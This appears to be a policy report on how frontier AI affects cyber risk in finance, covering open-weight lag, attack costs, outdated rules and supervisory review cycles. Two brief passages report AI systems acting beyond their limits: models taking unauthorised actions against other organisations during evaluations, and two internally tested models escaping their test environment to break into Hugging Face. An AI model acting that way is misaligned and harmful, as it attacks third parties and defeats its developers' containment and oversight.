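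Both ends of the new range come from GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in the comparison, released in June 2026. On narrow tasks it matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both about four months older. On "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on narrow tasks. On the network attack it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't a leading model on cyber tasks even when it was released.

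AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks to test with. But a long attack on a network is closer to the threat a bank faces, so the longer lag may be more relevant. AISI also could not tell whether the open models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they couldn't sustain such a long task. The second problem might be easier to fix with better supporting software. The testers made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter than they measured.

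The FPC's own estimate of the lag, also from July, is four to eight months. The FPC credits AISI for this figure, so its agreement with AISI's estimate is not independent confirmation. The lag appears to have narrowed since 2025, but this is based on two recent models, and the old and new ranges overlap. A supervisor could reasonably plan for a lag of about half a year and treat the trend as unknown.

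Even a constant lag leaves a substantial difference in ability when the best models are improving quickly. At the 4.7-month doubling time that AISI estimated in February, a model four to seven months behind can complete tasks about 35 to 55 percent as long as those the best model can complete. The lag could also change suddenly. The closed models that AISI matched with open-weight models all date from February 2026 or earlier, before the jump in capability with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI says its result does not predict whether open-weight models will make the same jump.

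### What an attack costs

A capability that is available but expensive is of little use to an attacker with little money. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that a full attack, from first entry to control of the network, uses about 100 million tokens, and calculate its cost from cloud companies' prices. AISI reports the cost of runs with the same number of tokens at the developers' advertised prices.

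| Model | Aldasoro and colleagues | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | $5,000–$10,000 | no figure |
| Other leading closed models | about a fifth as much (Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5, GPT-5.5) | about $85 (Opus 4.5 and 4.6) |
| GLM-5.2 | no figure | about $46 |
| Cheapest models | as little as $50–$100 (such as Grok or DeepSeek) | $1.19 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |

The two sets of figures differ by a factor of more than ten for similar models. A fifth of the Mythos price is $1,000 to $2,000, but AISI's runs on slightly older Claude models cost $85. The most likely reason is caching, which lets companies charge much less when a model rereads text it has already processed. During a long attack, a model rereads its own history at every step, so most of its tokens qualify for the lower price. Aldasoro and colleagues mention only the split between input tokens and the more expensive output tokens.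 If they left out caching, their estimates are closer to an upper limit than to a typical cost.

These prices are also per attempt, and an attempt may fail. The later version of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, so at $5,000 to $10,000 per attempt, a completed attack would cost roughly $8,000 to $17,000. GPT-5.5 succeeded in only 3 of 10, but its attempts cost a fifth as much, so a completed attack would cost about $3,300 to $6,700. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, so $46 paid for about a third of the attack. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost almost nothing but completed fewer steps.

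Cheap models are therefore a poor substitute for the best ones against a difficult target, but they let an attacker afford attempts on many easy ones. With $10,000, an attacker could make one or two attempts with Mythos Preview, if it had access. At AISI's prices, the same money would pay for over 200 attempts with GLM-5.2 or about 8,400 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The low price per attempt favours attacks on poorly defended organisations, including the small suppliers whose weakness drives the FPC's middle case.

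The figures exclude the attacker's own time, the computers needed to hide an attack's origin, and the work of turning access into money. Even the highest estimate is small for a state or a large criminal group. The price matters more for less skilled or poorer attackers, and Aldasoro and colleagues expect more of them to launch attacks as costs fall.

### Putting a date on a threat

A supervisor can combine the date of a capability with the diffusion lag to estimate when that capability will be widely available:

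date of wide availability ≈ date the capability appears in a restricted model + diffusion lag

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. With AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months, an open-weight model of similar ability would appear between early August and early November 2026. The FPC's range moves the end of that window to early December, and the older lag of 6 to 10 months would put the release between early October 2026 and early February 2027. GPT-6 Astra, the first model to solve "Zero Energy", came out in September 2026. If the 4-to-7-month lag holds, a model with that ability will become available for anyone to download between January and April 2027.

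Misuse can begin before these dates, because some attackers will get past the safeguards on closed models. The FPC also points out that open-weight models are so cheap that they could become dangerous before they fully catch up. But an attacker who downloads a capable model still needs time to build tools around it and choose targets. The method gives the date when restrictions on the closed model stop offering much protection, but it doesn't predict when attacks will happen.

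Cost also affects when attackers can use a capability. A state may be able to use it as soon as it gets access, while a small criminal group may have to wait until the price falls. AISI's comparison suggests that this wait can be short, because in two pairs of models the open one arrived at a lower price than the closed one. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, against $15.17 for Opus 4.6, the older closed model it matched. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, against $12.50 for the closed Opus 4.5.

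This calculation implies that firms that wait to see a capability before preparing for it may start too late. Suppose a bank needs 12 months to rebuild the way it tests and installs patches. With a lag of 4 to 7 months, the bank must start 5 to 8 months *before* any model demonstrates the capability, so it has to act on a forecast. Waiting for published test results would delay it further. AISI, for example, announced the "Zero Energy" results on 1 December, between two and three months after GPT-6 Astra came out.

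This way of dating a threat also misses dangers that begin before a hostile person gets the model, as happened in 2026. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) reports that advanced models took unauthorised actions against other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI. No malicious user had asked them to. The diffusion lag does not protect against such incidents, because the organisations that build and test the strongest models have them first. Prevention depends on how well those organisations contain their models, which financial supervisors do not oversee.

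### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026, the NCSC's blog post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. The attackers use agentic offensive frameworks, software that lets an AI model plan and carry out an attack step by step. Developers originally built these frameworks for authorised security tests. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers now combine them with cheap open models or with closed models, buying access from illegal resellers.

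Artex is the framework that has received the most attention. Attackers reportedly used it to break into the European Commission's systems in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. The NCSC names five others and expects particular tools to come and go. It says that such frameworks search more exhaustively than human attackers, learn from failure immediately and cost little to run at scale.

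The autumn attacks fit the dating method, but they are weaker evidence for it than their timing suggests. September was five months after the Mythos announcement, inside the 4-to-7-month window, and the attackers were using open models. According to the NCSC, however, none of the weaknesses were new, and the tools gave attackers no capability that a typical attacker would have lacked without them. The models were finding things like a forgotten access key or an unprotected connection between systems, which takes far less skill than Mythos Preview has. The attacks may therefore show that moderate skill had become cheap and easy to use, while the most advanced skills had yet to spread.

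Automated attacks were already becoming more common before Mythos Preview. Aldasoro and colleagues cite a global estimate that reported data breaches jumped in 2025 and that a growing share involved automated rather than human action. They warn that such data are incomplete and show the type of incident more reliably than the tools used, partly because attackers do not report their own attacks.

Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that NCSC officials said at the start of November that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws found. By then, software makers were fixing very large numbers of flaws. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used open-source operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month. If attackers eventually exploit the same share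 of flaws as before, twice as many flaws will mean twice as many exploited ones, and firms will have to defend themselves against all of them even though the share hasn't changed.

The lack of a matching rise in exploitation and the rise in attacks that the agency described three weeks later can both be true. Attackers can use a forgotten key, which is one organisation's mistake and does not appear in a database of software vulnerabilities, so attacks can increase even if attackers exploit no more published flaws than before.

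None of this evidence is specific to finance or records how much damage the attacks did. The NCSC's account is good evidence that attackers have started to use AI against organisations in many sectors, but it does little to show whether a well-defended bank is more likely to suffer a serious outage than it was a year ago.

### Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

Those who think AI favours attackers start from the fact that attacking costs less than defending. Aldasoro and colleagues write that a defender must protect every system all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in. Making it cheaper to find that way in can help attackers more, even if both sides adopt AI at the same speed. Hacking also suits AI models unusually well, because each step produces an error message or a log that the model can learn from. Defenders may have to spend more on computing just to detect a larger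 number of cheap attacks.

AI is also harder to use for defence than for attack. In *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), the NCSC explains that defenders can do a lot with AI but cannot use it in the same way as attackers. An attacker whose AI makes a mistake can usually try again, but a bank whose AI wrongly shuts down a payment system has caused the outage it wanted to prevent. David Chismon, a senior technical officer at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

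The financial authorities largely agree about the short term. The ESRB is concerned about this period because complex attacks now take far fewer resources and the financial system's software presumably contains many undiscovered flaws. In November the European Central Bank published an article on the subject, Wendelborn (2026), in *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus*. According to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026), the article warns that unequal access to advanced models puts even banks with strong security at risk. Unequal access could help either side, though. Trusted defenders got Mythos Preview before attackers did, but banks that were not among Anthropic's chosen partners did not benefit directly.

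The first argument in defenders' favour is that they get new models before attackers do. Restricted release gives software makers several months to find and fix flaws before an equally capable open-weight model appears. The surge in fixes at Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks suggests that software makers are using this time. Attackers' AI tools also generate a lot of activity that defenders can easily detect, although the NCSC warns that future tools may be stealthier. The NCSC believes that established good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen.

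The autumn data give some support both to those who expect attackers to gain and to those who expect defenders to gain. Attacks rose markedly, and firms have a growing number of flaws to patch. But by early November experts had seen no matching rise in exploitation, the attacks used familiar weaknesses, and the victims could have prevented most of them. Those who expect defenders to gain are assuming, however, that organisations will now take precautions that many have neglected for years. For the financial system, the outcome depends on whether the slowest important supplier takes them in time.

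The stock market's reaction was also ambiguous. Shares in several cybersecurity companies fell sharply after the Mythos announcement, although one might expect greater danger to increase demand for their products. Aldasoro and colleagues report that many people interpreted the fall as a sign that investors expected AI to make existing security products obsolete. They also offer a more hopeful explanation, that companies may need fewer outside products if AI strengthens their own defences.

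Much of the disagreement about the longer term is about whether serious software flaws will become scarce. If they do, a few years of intensive fixing could leave important software much safer than before, and the monthly number of fixes should eventually fall even as models improve. If each new model finds flaws that the last one missed, or if programmers and their AI tools keep writing new ones, the heavy patching load will be permanent. Aldasoro and colleagues consider this an open question, and the FPC advises firms to plan for a permanent load.

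## Do rules written for today's models go out of date?

Supervisors have to write rules before they know whether serious software flaws will become scarce. Some of those rules will describe AI as it is now. A *model-anchored rule* is one whose scope or demands depend on features of the AI models that existed when an authority wrote it, such as a list of named models or the amount of computing power behind them. The argument that such rules go out of date has three premises and a conclusion:

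1. The rule fixes some feature of the present.
2. That feature changes faster than the authority can revise the rule.
3. The outcome that the authority wants depends on that feature.
4. The rule therefore loses its effect.

The argument applies to a rule only if all three premises are true of it, and often one isn't. If an authority can change a number in the rule within weeks, rapid progress is only a nuisance. An outdated detail does no harm if it doesn't affect what firms must do. A rule can also fail by exempting dangerous models or by burdening harmless ones.

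The same argument applies to rules that don't mention AI at all, if they contain a number or an assumption that AI has changed.

### Named models

The ESRB's July note on frontier AI uses Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples because they were the only two models of this kind that companies had announced. The ESRB adds that its analysis applies to the whole class of models. This was sensible, because much of what it reported about the two examples was soon out of date.

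The facts about access changed fastest. The main text describes two schemes, Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, through which selected organisations could use the models to find and fix flaws. A footnote adds that Glasswing had effectively halted because Anthropic had suspended access for all customers, citing US export controls. EU institutions had no access at first, then some got it and lost it again. All this happened within about three months of the Mythos announcement.

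The models soon had successors, including Claude Fable 5.2. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports that Anthropic also had three unreleased models, and that the one from November scored well above Fable 5.2 on the company's own measure of general ability. The ESRB's chosen test, AISI's simulated company network "The Last Ones", also became outdated. Models from the end of 2025 completed an average of 34 percent of the attack, the newest models could complete all of it, and AISI has since moved on to a harder network.

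None of this undermines the ESRB's main conclusions. Whichever model is most advanced, attackers can still use a patch to find the flaw it fixes, and banks still share suppliers. The ESRB defines frontier models as advanced general-purpose models that can materially affect cyber attack or defence. This definition automatically covers new models with that ability, although someone has to decide what counts as "materially".

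Naming a specific model would matter much more in a binding requirement. Suppose a supervisor had told EU banks in May to check their software with Mythos Preview. Once Anthropic suspended access, no bank could have complied. Even if access had later returned, the rule would have required banks to use a model that newer ones had overtaken.

### Training compute

Laws that regulate AI developers often use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to determine which requirements apply. These laws don't apply to banks as such, but they affect which models' dangers developers have to assess and disclose. The EU's AI Act places extra requirements on models that pose "systemic risk", which include those trained with more than 10^25 operations. According to the National Law Review, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers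 developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold, and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats training compute as a first filter that picks out models for closer scrutiny through evaluations and risk assessments, not as a direct measure of danger. It also recommends that regulators update the thresholds and add other measures as the technology changes. The filter works as long as the most capable models also take the most compute to train.

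*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives a strong reason to doubt this. In it, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed on 4 December 2026 that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan attributes this to rapid improvement in algorithms, which lets developers get more capability from the same computing power.

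A LessWrong commenter, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that the statement says only "most", so the strongest Claude models could have used more than 10^26 operations, which is California's threshold. Some competitors' models appear to have exceeded it. Our World in Data estimates that GPT-6 Astra used about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, the highest estimate for any model.

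SB 53 applies to developers as well as models, so Anthropic remains covered if even one of its models is above the law's compute threshold. But the duty to publish a transparency report before release applies to each new *frontier model*, meaning one above that threshold. A Claude model below it could be among the most capable in the world and still not need a report under that provision.

A simple calculation shows how quickly better algorithms could defeat a fixed threshold. Suppose that training a model with a certain ability takes C operations today, the legal threshold is T, and the number of operations needed for the same ability falls by a factor of r each year. The time until a developer can train an equally able model without crossing the threshold is

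ln(C/T) / ln(r) years

For a model like GPT-6 Astra and California's threshold, C/T is about 9.4. If the number of operations needed fell threefold a year, a model below the threshold could have the same ability in about two years. At sixfold a year, it would take about 15 months. Both rates are hypothetical, but either would leave a legislature little time to act.

Meanwhile, developers keep using more compute to train models, which pushes ordinary models above regulatory thresholds. Our World in Data finds that the compute used to train notable models has grown roughly 4.3-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, it grows tenfold about every 19 months, and California's threshold is ten times the EU's. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, April 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit,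 concludes that regulators who use compute thresholds will have to either cope with many qualifying models or keep raising the threshold.

A fixed threshold can therefore become too high to catch some of the most capable models and, at the same time, low enough to cover ordinary ones. Kaplan's disclosure mostly concerns the first problem, and mainly in California, because a model trained with slightly under 10^26 operations is still far above the EU's threshold of 10^25. Under the AI Act, regulators can also classify a model as a systemic risk after evaluating its capabilities, whatever its training compute.

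Other measures of training have similar weaknesses. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies set limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later training teaches it to solve problems. Kaplan replied that pretraining loss misses everything the model gains in the later stage. According to Radar Digital, the Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. Kaplan also warned that limiting pretraining might lead developers to do more of the later training instead. Once a measure becomes a limit, it can go out of date faster because developers have a reason to make progress in ways it doesn't capture.

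California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes to the Legislature. Earlier drafts would have let the state's Attorney General change them directly, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024, he asked for an approach "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", but the law he signed a year later has a fixed number that only new legislation can change.

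SB 53's most visible gap so far involves internal testing rather than compute. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked the state to extend it to models still in training or evaluation.

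SB 53 was less than a year old when it missed a serious incident. Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the broader bill that Newsom vetoed, blames the veto. If he is right, SB 53 was too narrow from the start rather than out of date, and raising or lowering its compute threshold would not have helped.

### Patching deadlines

Firms that store, process or transmit payment card data have a fixed deadline for installing some security patches. Their industry standard, the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), requires them to install patches for critical vulnerabilities within one month of release and lets them set their own deadlines for other patches according to risk (the rule is reproduced in WithPCI's *Requirement 6.3.3*). This version was still current in September 2026, according to Bright Defense's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Sets New Baseline For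 Cardholder Data Security* (2026), although the council had asked for comments on it over the summer.

A one-month deadline for installing patches may have been reasonable when attackers needed weeks to turn a published flaw into a usable exploit. If they can now do so in less than a day, a firm that installs the patch on day 30 complies with the rule but is exposed to a working attack for about four weeks.

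The US government has already shortened its own deadlines for fixing security flaws. On 10 June 2026, CISA, the national cybersecurity agency, issued *BOD 26-04*, which requires civilian federal agencies to consider whether a flaw is exposed to the internet, whether attackers already exploit it, whether an attack can be automated, and how much control an attacker would gain. Agencies have three days to fix a flaw that is exposed, exploited, automatable and gives full control (Smith, 2026, *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*). CyberScoop describes this as a move from weeks to days for the most urgent flaws. Inside Privacy reports that CISA linked the directive to AI's effect on the number of flaws and the time available to fix them.

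Agencies had 180 days to prepare, until 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for the US government, set the same date for cloud companies to adopt matching rules. The deadline falls eight months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. CISA moved quickly for an authority writing binding rules, but if the time horizon on cyber tasks doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, it more than triples in eight months.

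The deadline's effect on security is less clear. CISA officials cite Verizon's finding that organisations fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before. The median time to a full fix was 43 days. Most organisations are not subject to CISA's directives, so these figures don't show how well federal agencies comply. But they suggest that the main obstacle is often the work of fixing the flaws. If a firm takes 43 days because of testing, staffing and slow suppliers, cutting its legal limit from 30 days to three won't speed it up unless the firm also changes how it works.

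An outdated patching deadline doesn't stop anyone from patching sooner. It does harm when firms treat it as a target, or when auditors accept compliance as proof of security. Enforcement also matters, and according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, CISA's earlier directive, from 2021, didn't penalise agencies that missed its deadlines.

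CISA tried to make the three-day limit achievable by letting agencies defer action on lower-risk vulnerabilities (CISA, 2026). At one large agency it studied, only 1 percent of vulnerabilities needed fixing within three days, while 60 percent could wait for the next system upgrade.

That trade depends on the 6,000 remaining low-risk while they wait. Frontier models can chain minor flaws into a serious attack, so that assumption is less safe than it used to be. An agency can raise a flaw's priority once attackers start to exploit it, but that doesn't protect the first victims.

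### Assumptions about the attacker

Banks rank vulnerabilities partly by how likely attackers are to exploit them. Banks may never have stated it explicitly, but that likelihood depends on how many people have the necessary skill, time and money. The ESRB believes that frontier AI makes it easier to become a serious threat to a financial institution, which increases the number of attackers a bank has to consider.

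Suppose a criminal group has a one in ten chance of breaking into a particular bank and would gain $200,000 if it succeeded. Its expected gain is $20,000 per attempt. If an attempt requires $50,000 of specialists' time, a group that only wants money won't bother. If a model cuts the cost to $5,000, the attack becomes worthwhile, even though the bank's defences and the flaw being exploited haven't changed. An earlier assessment that the attack was unlikely would now be wrong.

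States could already hire specialists, so the assumption is outdated mainly for criminals and less skilled attackers. RAND found that people with no cyber expertise can now solve hard hacking challenges in under an hour, which is evidence that the skill requirement has fallen, at least for self-contained tasks.

Assumptions about who has access to AI can go out of date just as quickly. In one of the ESRB's three hypothetical scenarios, a few powerful states keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to spy on EU banks. Open-weight models are only four to seven months behind closed ones on AISI's tests, so this scenario may apply only briefly to each new capability.

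Banks can revise such assumptions without a change in the law, as soon as they have evidence that a likelihood rating is wrong. But these assumptions are harder to notice than a deadline. Anyone who reads the standard can see a one-month deadline, whereas a rating of "unlikely" rarely comes with a note that it depends on hacking being expensive.

### Rules that never mention AI

Those who think existing rules are enough argue that a new model can't make a rule obsolete if the rule never mentions the technology. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act and the UK's operational resilience regime apply whatever causes a disruption. An exploit written by a model uses the same kind of flaw as one written by a person, and the same patch stops both.

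These rules applied to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Authorities did not have to define a frontier model, choose a compute threshold or prove that an attacker had used AI. The FCA, Bank of England and Treasury could respond the next month with a statement about existing duties. A rule based on the models and access schemes available that spring would have needed several corrections by December.

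Financial authorities have generally chosen this approach. *When machines attack* (2026), an occasional paper from the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the BIS that supports financial supervisors, reviewed authorities' responses to frontier AI. It found that they are converging on a strategy of strengthening existing frameworks for cyber risk and operational resilience and adapting supervisory expectations, without creating new AI-specific cyber regimes. They increasingly emphasise governance that allows timely decisions, faster patching, and better response and recovery. The paper concludes that frontier AI leaves the foundations of cyber resilience largely unchanged, but that firms must carry out established practices faster and more intensively.

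The paper is good evidence of what authorities have decided, but not that the decision will work. Authorities may prefer existing frameworks partly because they can use these immediately, while a new regime would take years. The paper also dates from 9 September, before AISI published its "Zero Energy" results.

The autumn attacks give the approach some support. They exploited known weaknesses, which suggests that firms mostly need to follow existing rules better. This could change if attackers start to use flaws that no one else has found, because firms can't patch those. Even then, a duty to limit the damage and recover quickly would apply.

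### The numbers inside neutral rules

Technology-neutral rules can still contain numbers that go out of date. The payment-card standard's one-month deadline is technology-neutral because it applies to every critical patch, however attackers might exploit the flaw, but AI has made it look too long. The Financial Stability Institute concludes that firms must do the same things faster, which points to the same weakness because the required speed is often a number chosen when attackers were slower.

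Some assumptions are harder to spot. The requirement to test a change before it goes live is based on the assumption that a careless change is usually more dangerous than a short delay. If an exploit appears within hours of a patch, the delay may be more dangerous for some systems, and a rule that once protected them could leave them exposed.

UK firms must also set an *impact tolerance*, the longest disruption they may allow to an important service, and show that they can stay within it in a *severe but plausible scenario*. Neither term refers to AI, but what is plausible depends on what attackers can do. A firm might once have dismissed a same-day attack on itself and two of its suppliers as implausible, because few groups had enough skilled people. If cheap models let attackers do this without those people and the firm keeps its old scenario, it may pass a test that no longer reflects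 the danger.

The payment-card standard already contains a more durable alternative to its patching deadline. The Art of Service's *PCI DSS 4.0 6.3.3* gives the objective for firms that take the standard's "customised approach" as preventing attackers from using a known vulnerability to compromise the firm's systems. This is an outcome-based standard, which states the result a firm must achieve and lets the firm choose how to achieve it. It stays strict as attackers get faster. A firm with no other protection that takes 30 days to install a patch could meet the deadline but clearly fail the objective.

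The objective is much harder to check, though. An auditor can compare the date a vendor released a patch with the date a firm installed it. Deciding whether a firm's defences would stop an attack takes skilled judgment and depends on the auditor's view of what attackers can do, which can also be out of date.

Supporters of neutral rules are therefore right that broad duties last, but supervisors still have to look for the numbers and assumptions that firms and auditors use to apply those duties, and decide how often to revisit them.

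### Certainty, cost and equal treatment

One good reason to leave slightly outdated rules alone is legal certainty, the principle that people should be able to tell in advance what the law requires of them. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the people who review California's law each year must consider whether developers can tell before training a model that the law will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

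A compute threshold does well on the first two. A developer can plan to stay below 10^26 operations, but can't be sure what a model will be able to do until after training and testing it. Outside verification is harder than it looks. About half the notable models in Epoch AI's database, including many of the newest leading ones, have no compute figure, and Anthropic says people have often overestimated how much compute its models used.

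Changing rules too early can also do harm. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in which premature rules can entrench ineffective policies, while delay can leave society exposed to serious risks. They see SB 53 as a way to ease the dilemma because it requires companies to disclose evidence that later rules can draw on. On this view, a limited law with an imperfect threshold can still be worth having. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* also defends the law's limited scope, but argues that the law's value depends partly on whether California keeps updating its definition of "frontier".

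Banks have new work to do each time the rules are revised. The ESRB notes that some costs of defending against frontier AI are fixed, such as software licences, staff and dealing with regulators, so they are a greater burden for smaller institutions. If adapting to a new rule costs €2 million, that is 0.02 percent of annual revenue for a bank with €10 billion and 2 percent for one with €100 million. Having to adapt every year could weaken the small firms and suppliers whose security most needs to improve, especially if it takes specialists away from patching.

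Smaller AI companies, or people speaking for them, have made a similar complaint about thresholds. In October, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, attacked a draft federal bill that would treat models above 10^25 operations as frontier models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his prediction that the bill would eventually cover much smaller startups. The forecasts of growing model numbers support this concern. But it is an argument for changing the threshold over time, which is hard to reconcile with a general preference for stable rules.

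Equal treatment is a stronger argument for neutral rules than for stable ones. Under a compute threshold, two models with the same hacking ability can face different duties because one developer used 0.9 × 10^26 operations and the other 1.1 × 10^26. Neutral rules avoid this, and they also treat two banks with the same outage alike, even if only one can show that the attacker used AI.

Legal certainty is harder to reconcile with neutral rules. Firms get the most certainty from exact numbers, which are also the parts of a rule most likely to go out of date. Broad duties last longer because they leave more to judgment. A bank that must patch less critical flaws "within an appropriate time frame", the wording used in the card standard, can't be sure that three weeks is acceptable until an auditor or supervisor tells it.

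## How supervisors reassess the risk on short cycles

A supervisor that relies on broad duties still has to notice when the numbers and assumptions behind them stop being true. Its review cycle is the interval at which it formally reassesses a risk or revises a requirement. Responding to a risk can take longer than that interval, because the supervisor has to gather evidence, judge what it means and tell firms, then check what they did once they have acted. For example, a committee that meets every three months may oversee banks that need two years to replace an old system.

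### How much changes between reviews

With a doubling time of d months, the time horizon grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t months. The table shows this growth for AISI's two estimates of the doubling time, 4.7 months and 8 months.

| Interval | Example | Growth at 4.7 months | Growth at 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | FPC meetings | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| 12 months | Yearly reviews and tests under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act | 5.9 times | 2.8 times |
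| 36 months | Threat-led penetration tests under the same act | about 200 times | 23 times |

The act (DORA) requires most EU financial firms to review how they manage technology risk, and to test the systems behind their important services, at least once a year. Authorities also select some firms for threat-led penetration tests, which imitate real attacks, as those in the UK's CBEST scheme do. These firms must undergo a test at least every three years, though an authority can ask a particular firm to test more or less often.

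The three-year figures extend the trend much further than the data allow, but even the slower estimate gives a large increase. A firm that passed a test in early 2025 has little reason to assume the result will still hold in early 2028.

A supervisor can also use the formula to decide how often to review. To stop the horizon growing by more than a factor g between reviews, it must review every d × log₂(g) months. At a 4.7-month doubling time, that is every 4.7 months for a limit of twofold growth and every 2.7 months for a limit of 1.5-fold growth. Quarterly reviews are about right for a supervisor that can accept a little over 50% growth between reviews.

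Financial authorities already review different policies at different intervals. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026), the committee reviews the UK's countercyclical capital buffer, an extra layer of capital that banks hold against a downturn, every quarter. It reviews its instructions on banks' leverage every year. In October the Prudential Regulation Authority proposed to update some of its regulatory thresholds automatically every five years. These intervals would make little sense for AI, but they are a precedent for writing the date of the next review into a policy from the start.

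### Growth in the horizon is not growth in risk

An attacker cares about the chance of success against a particular target. A longer horizon raises that chance by different amounts for different tasks, so a sixfold longer horizon doesn't mean six times the risk. If a model's 50 percent horizon grows from 1 hour to 5.9 hours, the logistic curve that testers use to estimate horizons, with b set to 1, puts its chance of completing a 20-hour attack at 23 percent, up from 5 percent, while its chance of completing a ten-minute task rises only from 86 to 97 percent.

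These are also chances of success in a test, and Bailey (2026) cautioned in a 9 July letter to the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee that success in tests may not carry over to well-defended targets. Risk can also rise when the most capable models have not improved, for example if a company releases an open-weight model that matches last year's best or many banks move to the same cloud provider.

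A single quarter's growth is hard to detect. The top of METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was about twelve times the bottom, while the expected growth over three months is only 1.6-fold. Some of the error affects every model in the same way and cancels out when testers compare models, but the rest can easily hide three months of progress. A committee that meets quarterly will usually learn more from particular events, such as a model solving a test that no earlier model could, attackers adopting a new tool, or a supplier outage that stops several banks at once.

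### The EU's warning and the banks' plans

The ESRB's General Board rated systemic cyber risk as "elevated" in March 2026 and "severe" in June, according to *Frontier AI Models Could Strain Cyber Resilience in the Financial System* (2026), a notice from Malta's financial regulator, the MFSA. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview between the two ratings, on 7 April. In a formal warning dated 25 June and published on 7 July, the ESRB called on operators of payment and settlement systems to review their security thoroughly, and on the authorities that oversee those systems to make sure they are protected.

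On the day the warning came out, the European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, wrote to their chief executives. According to the law-firm blog Regulation Tomorrow, the ECB wanted each bank to assess without delay how the new threats affected it and to write an action plan with concrete measures, the staff and money to carry them out, named responsibilities and a timetable. The plan had to cover immediate priorities and longer-term strategy. Banks had until 31 October to send it to their Joint Supervisory Team, the group of ECB and national officials that supervises each bank.

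| Step | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| ESRB gathers evidence and reaches a judgement | 7 April to 25 June | 79 |
| ESRB publishes the warning | 25 June to 7 July | 12 |
| Banks write action plans | 7 July to 31 October | 116 |

Planning took more than half of these 207 days, and most of the work to carry out the plans came afterwards. At the 4.7-month doubling time, the horizon would grow about 2.7-fold over the whole period.

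AI capabilities advanced while the banks were writing their plans. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, solved the "Zero Energy" range, which no model had solved in July, but AISI did not announce this until a month after the banks' deadline. A plan based on July's published evidence would therefore have understated what attackers might soon be able to do. Its measures would not necessarily have been wrong, because faster patching and better recovery help against both generations of models. But its timetable could easily be wrong if the bank spread the work over several years, believing it had that long.

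The ECB intended each supervisory team to discuss the plan with its bank and monitor progress. It also intended to compare all the plans to find common problems and share its conclusions with the banks. This comparison is most relevant to systemic risk, since supervisors cannot tell from a single bank's plan whether thirty others depend on the same small supplier to fix their software.

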